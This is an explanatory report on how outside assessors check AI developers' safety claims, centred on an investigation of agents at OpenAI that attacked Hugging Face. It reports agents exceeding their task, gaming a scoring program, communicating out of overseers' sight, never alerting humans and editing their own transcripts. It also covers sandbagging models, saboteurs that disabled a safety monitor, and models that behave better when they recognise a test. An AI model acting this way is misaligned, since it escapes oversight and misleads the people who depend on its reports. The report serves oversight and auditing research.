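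During this visit, the investigators decoded many of the files that agents had shared, worked out roughly when each action happened, and began to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They better understood how agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they sent, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been.

The assessors also measured how much they were missing. Of 100 messages they sampled at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the agent that had written the message among their transcripts in only three of those 15 cases. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

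A sample of 15 gave only a rough answer, because three out of 15 is 20 per cent and six is 40 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of them and, after allowing for matches the search had missed, estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After two visits and four days of work, the investigators had therefore not seen the transcripts behind about 70 per cent of the activity they were trying to explain.

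The assessors warned in their second draft, on 7 August, that they might be missing important events. OpenAI responded on 12 August by sharing its larger check and inviting the assessors to examine a more complete set of transcripts. Before they went, they told OpenAI what they would need to verify that this set was more complete, and the company agreed to provide most of it.

#### After the third visit

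On 15 and 16 August the investigators received 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI selected them with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board, much as the investigators had proposed. Some were already in the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300.

The investigators repeated their check on another 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified the likely agent for six more. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

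The new transcripts showed that the investigators had misunderstood the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in the agents' messages and reasoning. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' large joint projects, but it was an agent's name. Usually it referred to one particular agent, which had organised much of the work and issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators traced the assignments given to 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this one.

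The assessors had the full message board from the end of the first visit, so more messages would not have solved the problem. They needed the transcripts of the agents that sent and received the messages, which showed who had written what and how the recipients understood it. A developer that handed over only the board could truthfully have said that it had provided every message in its copy, and its assessors could still have misunderstood who was in charge.

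With the fuller set, the investigators could also sort messages by project and reconstruct the order in which the projects developed. The resulting detailed account resolved much of their earlier uncertainty about coordination. They also learned that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

| Visit | Evidence available by the end | What the investigators believed | What later data corrected |
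|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts; full message board, received late on the last day | They could not draw confident conclusions | OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with an explanation of how OpenAI had selected it | They understood the agents' reasoning better but not how sophisticated the coordination was | The transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity; "PHASEONE" was an agent |
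| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full message board | They had most of the relevant activity and could reconstruct the main projects | Small gaps remained when they published |

#### What they concluded

The final report appeared on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators got the figure of 700 by searching all 1,300 transcripts, which they could not have done in early August, when they had only 285.

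The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked, and only secondarily to find the answers. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In the whole set, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

OpenAI also asked whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues answered that it had. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. The question was fair and the answer helps anyone designing such tests, but it doesn't show whether the same models would behave well on tasks they could complete honestly.

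#### What they could not examine

The investigators could not run the main model involved. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was fair by the standard of access parity, but it prevented an important kind of experiment, in which the investigators would have put the model in a similar situation with solvable tasks, or without a message board, to see what changed.

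They also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for each dataset. But OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times, and they described the nine researchers they interviewed over the three visits as forthcoming.

The investigation was also limited to the agreed dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not consider that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, or that they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, which is reasonable for a study of that attack. But somebody deciding whether to keep training or using these models would want to know whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether agents might do something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. These questions were out of scope,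 as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairs.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the three investigators could read only selected passages. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The company removed the model's cybersecurity filters, which had initially got in the way, and by the last visit had raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Without those changes, analysing the fuller dataset would have taken much longer.

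The AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and could make malicious behaviour sound innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule this out. They checked what they could by hand, but some of the report's anecdotes remain less certain than its counts of messages and agents.

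#### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI used the investigation to prepare its own report, published the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report beforehand and did not assess the company's planned repairs, so it's hard to say which of OpenAI's later safety measures, if any, resulted from their findings. They clearly did affect the evidence they received, because OpenAI let them come back both times they explained why the data were inadequate.

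The timing would have been awkward before a release. The investigators sent OpenAI the draft based on the fuller data on 19 August, three weeks after they agreed on the questions. The hypothetical developer described earlier, which called an assessor three weeks before launch, would have received the draft on launch day. It would have received provisional findings sooner, but these would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

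### How many of the cases came before a decision?

| Case | Decision at stake | Did the evidence come first? | Known change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Release | Yes, partly as assurances | None |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | A second version of the report |
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, May 2026 | Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | METR expected revisions to the report |
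| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | None in particular | Not applicable | None made public |
| Pilot inside Anthropic, March 2026 | None in particular | Not applicable | Repairs to some monitoring and security weaknesses |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | The decisions that allowed the break-in | No | More data for the investigators; findings used in OpenAI's own report |

Of these six cases, only the GPT-5 evaluation clearly came before the decision it was meant to inform, and it was also the case in which METR had to accept the most without verification. The deeper work either came after a release or an incident, or was not tied to a decision.

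METR has tested other models before release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It also lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But these were primarily tests of models. About two weeks after METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, agents running on that model helped attack Hugging Face. Testing what one model can do alone would not necessarily show how hundreds of agents might behave once they could talk to one another.

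In October 2026 METR also published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, similar to the pilot at Anthropic. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses there too. This supports the suspicion that questionnaires miss a good deal, since OpenAI had answered one only months earlier and could hardly have reported weaknesses it had not yet discovered.

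None of the six cases is publicly known to have stopped, delayed or altered a release. Companies seldom explain what nearly changed their minds, so assessors may have had more influence than this suggests. The clearest practical result is the set of repairs Anthropic made after the March pilot, when it had no launch pending.

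## Does earlier and fuller evidence make assessments more accurate?

It follows from theory and simple arithmetic that fuller evidence makes it harder for a developer to mislead an assessor by choosing what to show. Whether assessors use the extra evidence well is less certain, and experimental results are mixed. Real cases can't settle the question because nobody knows the right answers. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but no one can check that conclusion against the true risk. In experiments, researchers can measure accuracy by planting a fault in a model and counting how often auditors find it.

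### When silence is bad news

In the 1980s, economists worked out how a listener should interpret evidence that someone else has selected. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does, and who may withhold facts but may not lie. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

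Suppose four developers have each measured how much misbehaviour their monitors catch, and the rates are 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent. An assessor knows these four figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all four stay silent, the assessor's best guess for each is the average, 60 per cent. The developer at 90 can improve on that by disclosing its figure. The average for the other three is then 50, so the developer at 70 discloses too. That leaves an average of 40, so the developer at 50 also discloses. The assessor then knows that the last developer's rate is 30, even if that developer stays silent.

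This argument only works if the assessor knows that every developer has a figure to disclose. If it applied to AI assessment, legislators would hardly need to require disclosure, since assessors could assume the worst about anything they hadn't seen.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold even information that wouldn't help a competitor. In one of his models, investors don't know whether the manager has any information. If we add four developers that have never measured their catch rates, and the assessor would guess 60 per cent for each, the developers at 90 and 70 still disclose. The other six are silent, and their average is (4 × 60 + 50 + 30) ÷ 6, or about 53 per cent. The assessor can't tell which of the six have measured their rates, so it credits each with 53, and the developers at 50 and 30 now do better by staying silent. *Disclosure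 when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that disclosure is only partial when investors cannot tell ignorance from concealment.

Dye's condition fits AI assessment much better than Milgrom's. Developers often haven't measured what an assessor would like to know. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated some stages of its monitoring. If a test result is missing, the developer may never have run the test, the test may have broken, or the model may have failed it. The developer may also be protecting a trade secret, so even a company with good results may have a reason to withhold them.

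An assessor can get closer to Milgrom's condition by asking whether a particular record exists, provided the developer has to answer truthfully. This is another argument for making developers explain specifically why they refuse a request, because a developer that calls a file too sensitive to share confirms that the file exists. Requiring every developer to run a certain test would also help, since "we never measured it" would no longer be an acceptable answer.

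Assessors also have to be sceptical enough about evidence they haven't seen. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about information they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. AI assessors get little such feedback, because a danger they missed may take months to appear, or may never appear.

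### Five passes out of how many?

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. This assumption is useless when the facts are test results that can only be passes or failures, because the seller shows only passes and no result can be better than a pass.

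Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe model with probability 0.6. The assessor at first thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the developer reports five passes.

If the developer ran five tests and disclosed all of them, the calculation is as follows:

1. A safe model passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774.
2. An unsafe model passes all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078.
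3. The assessor started at even odds, so the probability that the model is safe is 0.774 ÷ (0.774 + 0.078), or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose the developer ran twenty tests and reported only five that the model passed. The assessor should ask how likely each kind of model was to pass at least five of the twenty. A safe model was practically certain to, but an unsafe model passes 12 on average and has a 99.97 per cent chance of passing at least five. The probability of safety is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9997), or 50.01 per cent, so the assessor has learned almost nothing from five genuine, accurately reported passes.

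| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a safe model supplies five passes | Chance that an unsafe model does | Probability of safety after seeing five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 23.3% | 81% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 83.4% | 55% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.97% | 50% |

A single hidden test lowers the probability of safety by ten percentage points. If the assessor doesn't know how many tests were run, and thinks five and twenty are equally likely, the probability is about 62 per cent. An assessor who wrongly assumes the five passes are the full set of results will put the probability at 91 per cent when the evidence supports 50 per cent.

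The fifteen missing results would probably have shown whether the model was safe. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, and each failure divides them by eight. The probability of safety is 99.9 per cent after 19 passes out of 20, which is typical of the safe model, but only about 1 in 68,000 after 12 out of 20.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Twenty versions of the same question would provide much less evidence than twenty different questions, even if the developer disclosed every version.

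### Experiments with planted faults

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that limited access made outside evaluations less rigorous. But in *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues thought that black-box access would be more than enough in many cases. They compared black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. They also pointed out that an auditor can learn little from training data alone. A company could use the same data to build a fair hiring system or a discriminatory one, and the auditor would have to run the finished system to find out which it had built.

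Researchers have since tested such claims with auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors discovered it. That was encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how much any one kind of access contributed.

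*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a harder game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could study transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers.

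In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. This revealed the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores jumped after training on a single correct example. But they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Calling every model honest would have been right for three, though it would have missed both sandbaggers.

The extra access probably helped, but the same people were also studying the same models for longer, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional 80 person-hours. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an assessor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, but it is still a problem for one who wants to know whether the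 model is deceptive.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. After each one, it made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

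With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to 52–58 per cent, and none of them examined the model's internal workings. They used a second AI to generate many varied prompts in unusual formats, for example by having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

White-box tools, which look inside the model, raised average success from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the most effective training against confession. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity and was meant to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22 per cent. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

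This is evidence that adding another kind of access does not always make an audit more accurate. It is weaker evidence that white-box access is of little use, because the investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than the best models now available. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A human specialist or a stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

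The clearest experimental result in favour of fuller evidence comes from Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and wrote summary reports with average scores. A human auditor then had two hours to work out which models were which.

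He got all five right. He identified one of the three saboteurs from the reports and averages alone, but caught the other two only by opening the most suspicious transcripts. An assessor who had received only the summaries would probably have missed those two, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

The task was fairly easy because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one disabled its detection of misbehaviour instead. The human auditor also does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider might have needed longer to recognise what mattered.

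### Models that recognise tests

The crash-test comparison fails if a model can tell that it is being tested, because, unlike a car, it could then behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

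The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models the newest did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models would probably score higher. The scores depend partly on which transcripts are used, because all the models recognised Claude's real-use transcripts as real more easily.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether models think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. Test designers increasingly examine both. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The study also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, and whether they tended to do so.

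There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's remarks about being in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An assessor who ran the first test without the edit would have measured little more than half the rate found with the remarks removed.

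Full disclosure of test results doesn't solve this. If the unsafe model in the earlier example recognises 80 per cent of tests and passes those as often as a safe model would, its overall pass rate rises from 60 to 88 per cent. The probability that a model is safe after passing five out of five fully disclosed tests then falls from 91 per cent to 0.774 ÷ (0.774 + 0.528), or 59 per cent.

Chains of thought help the assessor tell when this is happening. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it was being tested 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent during training. An assessor who reads such remarks knows to discount a clean result. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model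 put its awareness into words only 0.8 per cent of the time. Using a different technique, which translates internal activity into sentences, it found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time.

These percentages may be too high or too low, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised. The auditors in the sandbagging game had similar detectors, which raised false alarms on harmless habits. However, when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

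An assessor with ordinary access could not have run that experiment, or the one on o3. Apollo Research concludes that developers should give assessors raw chains of thought, the freedom to do further training, and access to internal activity. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from such access, but it makes a good case for using it to check whether a test result is believable. The experiments give weaker support for white-box access as a general method for finding hidden faults.

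### Logs, interviews and records

None of these experiments gave auditors monitoring logs, incident records or interviews with staff. They all tested what an auditor can learn from a model, but many of the most important claims are about the company that develops it.

Without records, an assessor can't check some of those claims, such as the "80 per cent detection" that turned out to mean 36 per cent. Nobody has measured how often real assessors with the logs would find such a gap, or how often assessors without them would guess correctly that one existed.

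Brundage and colleagues base part of their argument on other industries, where companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories. They argue that AI developers could do the same under similar controls. The comparison shows that confidential access is workable, but it is less convincing as evidence that access makes assessments more accurate. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, while an assessor examining an AI company's monitoring usually has no outside party to ask.

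The real cases offer somewhat better evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, for instance, fuller transcripts showed that the investigators had misread "PHASEONE". But an assessor who receives more data and more time at once can't easily tell which helped.

A proper experiment would not be very difficult. A developer could plant several faults in a copy of its monitoring system, such as a kind of agent that no monitor covers or a filter that discards serious flags. It could give some assessors its usual summary and others the underlying logs, then count the faults each group found and the false alarms each raised. It could also vary when assessors receive the logs, since none of the auditing games tested whether evidence is more useful early in an assessment than late.

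### Does more time help?

Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on access levels that a longer assessment should reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability or mistaking a fluke for one. The assessor has time to design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and rerun doubtful ones.

This reasoning is sensible, but the auditing games suggest that the effect depends on the problem. Two hours were enough to catch saboteurs that made no effort to hide. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and did very poorly. Taylor and colleagues later tried several more techniques without the time limit and found no strong evidence that these would have let the auditors win. The lack of a good method seems to have limited the auditors more than the lack of time.

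Short deadlines probably do the most harm when one answer leads to another request, as happened repeatedly in the investigation at OpenAI. An honest assessor may also narrow its scope to fit the time, as SecureBio did with Astra. Its report can then be accurate but cover less, and a developer can cause this by bringing the assessor in late.

### Adopting the developer's framing

Evidence can also make an assessor less accurate by directing attention to the wrong things. In part of their experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, including some that agents without summaries almost never raised.

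With the summaries, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The summaries helped with some behaviours. For example, the agent recognised models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. It had been good at finding that behaviour by itself, but stopped looking for it once it had the summaries.

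A developer's risk report could plausibly have the same effect on a human reader. It describes the dangers the company considered, the tests it chose and why it found the results reassuring. An assessor could spend three weeks checking this without thinking of a danger that the report leaves out. But the agents in the experiment were not people, and human assessors can resist this effect, as METR did when it objected to the narrow focus of Anthropic's case on automated research.

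This conflicts somewhat with the European rule that online platforms should send auditors their internal documents before work begins. One solution would be for part of the team to write its own list of risks and tests before reading the developer's account, while colleagues start on the documents. This would take little extra work, and the assessor could later compare that list with the developer's. Developers could also send raw records along with their summaries so that assessors can check the summaries.

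### Too much to read

A developer can overwhelm an assessor by sharing too many raw records. Treutlein and colleagues report that their automated auditor almost always judged individual transcripts correctly, but lost the evidence of sabotage when it combined thousands of them into one report. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, and these minor cases obscured the serious ones.

Averages are especially likely to hide rare events. Suppose an AI tool scores 2,000 transcripts for misconduct on a scale of one to ten. If 1,990 transcripts average 2 and the other ten show blatant sabotage and score 10, the overall average is 2.04. A rise from 2 to 2.04 would probably not prompt an investigation, but anyone who sorted the transcripts by score would see the sabotage at the top of the list.

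Assessors can hardly avoid relying on AI to read for them, even though it can make errors like those the investigators at OpenAI found in their agents' work. AI investigators can also fail to use the tools they have. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, agents with access to raw text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of runs, even though a version of that tool that generated the prompts automatically was the best one tested.

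Treutlein's audit suggests a reasonable division of labour, in which AI scores every transcript and a person reads the highest-scoring ones before anyone writes a summary. The person can still miss a dangerous transcript if the AI gives it a low score. An assessor could estimate how often that happens by adding transcripts of known misconduct and counting how many the AI fails to rank near the top.

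## How can an assessor tell whether the evidence is complete and genuine?

A month of agent logs can be incomplete or false in three ways. The developer may have left records out, for instance by exporting sessions from its main computing cluster and forgetting a smaller one. Someone may have altered records, such as the times at which staff opened serious flags. Or the developer's systems may never have recorded an event, for instance because an agent worked through a route that no logger covers.

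These failures call for different checks. Sealing a log against later editing, for example, does nothing to recover a session that no system recorded.

| What went wrong | Checks that can reveal it | What those checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence left out | A list of everything that exists, random samples from it, staff interviews | Whole systems missing from the list |
| Evidence altered | Digital fingerprints of the records, lodged with an outsider in advance | Changes made before the developer lodged the fingerprints |
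| Evidence never recorded | A second record that someone else keeps, live tests | Events that neither record captured |

Even an honest developer can have all three problems and may hand over unreliable records. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset.

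### How many records should an assessor read?

Suppose a share *p* of the records shows a problem and the assessor draws *n* of them at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one problem is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.5 per cent of the records show a problem, reading 100 gives the assessor only a 39 per cent chance of seeing one. For a 95 per cent chance, the assessor needs 598 records, and for 99 per cent, 919. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample, but it rises steeply as problems become rarer. In the earlier example, where about one in every 3,500 actions the monitor left unflagged was harmful, the assessor would need to read about 10,500 records for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

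If all 598 records are clean, the assessor can be fairly confident that the true rate of problems is below 0.5 per cent. A log of a million records could still contain almost 5,000 problems. The calculation also holds only if the reader recognises every problem. If an AI tool reads the records and notices only four in five problems, the assessor needs 748 records instead of 598.

The formula only works if the assessor samples from the full population. Suppose a developer holds 100,000 sessions, of which 500 show a problem, but the list it gives the assessor leaves out 400 of those 500. The list is 99.6 per cent complete, yet the chance that a random sample of 598 sessions includes at least one with the problem falls from 95 to 45 per cent. If the list leaves out all 500, the assessor could read every session on it without finding the problem.

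Before the assessor chooses a sample, the developer has to disclose a list of every session. The list could give each session's number, date, length and location without revealing what any agent did. The developer would then have to produce each session the assessor picked or explain why it couldn't. The assessor can compare the list with records that other teams keep for other reasons, such as computing bills. If agents used 40,000 hours of computing time in March and the listed sessions account for 31,000, some sessions are probably missing.

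An assessor can test the records on a list by sampling from it, but to test whether the list is complete, the assessor has to start with evidence from outside the list and trace it back. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows this distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check both whether the recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

The investigators at OpenAI worked backwards in this way when they picked random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts behind them. This let them estimate how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered, but they couldn't use it to find agents that had never posted on the board. Agents also shared some files through outside services, and the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board.

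### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log allows an outsider to detect later changes. It relies on hashes, which are the digital fingerprints in the table above. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same one. The log works as follows:

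1. The software combines the first record with a fixed starting value and computes a hash.
2. It combines the second record with the first hash and computes a second hash. It continues like this, so each hash depends on every earlier record.
3. Every night, the developer sends the latest hash and the number of records to an outsider.
4. When the assessment begins, the assessor recomputes the chain from the developer's records and compares the result with what the outsider holds.

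If someone edits record 400 out of 1,000, its hash and every later hash change, so the final hash no longer matches. If the log still contains the old hashes, the assessor can also find the first mismatch. The checking program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports its position.

Without the outsider, anyone who controls the log can edit record 400 and recompute all the later hashes, and the new chain will pass the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, acknowledges that the system's log has this weakness while one party runs both the log and the checking program. Whoever controls the log could also delete the last 200 records. The first 800 would still form a valid chain, so the outsider needs the count as well as the hash.

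The outsider could be the assessor, a regulator or a commercial timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging and restricting what AI agents do, points out that EU law presumes data is intact if it has a timestamp from an officially qualified service.

Lodging a hash takes little effort and doesn't disclose the records, so a developer can do it even for files it isn't ready to show anyone. But a hash lodged on the day the assessor arrives can't show whether the records were edited before then. If an assessor wants to examine a decision from March, the developer must have lodged its hashes in March, before it knew which files the assessor would request.

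A developer could also seal the whole evidence file just before it decides to release a model. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes this as part of a licensing scheme that blocks approval if a required type of evidence is missing. The scheme is only a blueprint, and even a bad test report would satisfy the check. Still, a sealed file would let an assessor establish what evidence the developer had when it decided, and would prevent the developer from quietly adding a favourable test later.

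A hash cannot prove that a record was true when it was written. If a log entry records that a person reviewed a flag at 14:05, and nobody did, the hash chain will preserve the false entry. A chain also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes this kind of log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of the software that runs an agent. The software's own hash chain flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

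### A record that someone else keeps

A hypothetical case from Zhao shows how a second record helps. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signatures and hashes are all valid. But the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four such emails from the same account.

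The gateway's record proves that a fourth email went out, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would have the auditor call this email "undecidable" and name the record that would settle the question, such as one identifying the program that sent it. This is better than assuming guilt or innocence, and the firm learns what to record next time.

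A claim like the firm's is much easier to refute than to support. One email that clearly went out without approval refutes it, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, and then has to match every email to an approval.

AI developers could use network gateways, computing schedulers or the systems that grant agents their permissions in the same way. Zhao treats a record as independent if another team runs the system and the agent's team can't change the record. This is reasonable if the worry is a misbehaving agent or a careless team, but not if senior management might be deceiving the assessor, since it controls both teams. An outside cloud provider's records would be better. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that only their highest level of assurance, which nobody can yet provide, could rule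 out serious deception by a company.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Good evidence is of limited use if the assessor is beholden to the developer or uses AI tools with the same blind spots as the system being audited. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade the evidence, the assessor's independence from the developer, and the tools' independence from the system, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Under their September protocol, the lowest of these three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit.

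| Grade | Who controls the assessor? | What do the assessor's AI tools share with the system examined? | Who could tamper with the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reviews itself | The same model, software tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some software tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The developer or its provider, by rewriting logs |
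| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone seals them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the assessor, with enforceable access | No AI components | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The argument for using the lowest grade rather than an average is that an adversary needs only one weak point. An assessor appointed by a regulator can be independent and still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer has rewritten the logs. An average would hide this weakness because a high grade for independence would offset a low grade for evidence.

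The investigation at OpenAI can serve as an example, although Ghanem and Al-Bander did not grade it themselves:

- **Assessor: 2.** METR and Redwood Research are separate from OpenAI, and METR took free credits but no payment. They had no enforceable right to the evidence, however, which rules out a 3.
- **AI tools: 0.** GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the same model had powered some of the agents in the attack.
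- **Evidence: 1.** The transcripts came from OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators described no outside seal that would have revealed changes by the company.

The overall grade is the lowest of 2, 0 and 1, which is 0.

This grade seems harsh for the most detailed public investigation so far, and it doesn't mean the findings were wrong. The investigators also checked some of them by hand, and those checks would get a better grade for tools. But the grading shows what to improve first. If the investigators had repeated the main analysis with another company's model and software, the evidence would have become the weakest part and the overall grade would have been 1. A grade of 2 would have required OpenAI to start depositing hashes of its transcripts with an outsider before the incident.

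The overall grade can hide large differences between audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled how often different audits would catch and report faults, and found that the worst-case rate for audits with a grade of 1 ranged from zero to 52 per cent. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades alongside the lowest. They assumed the model's inputs instead of measuring them, and warn against reading the results as detection rates for real audits.

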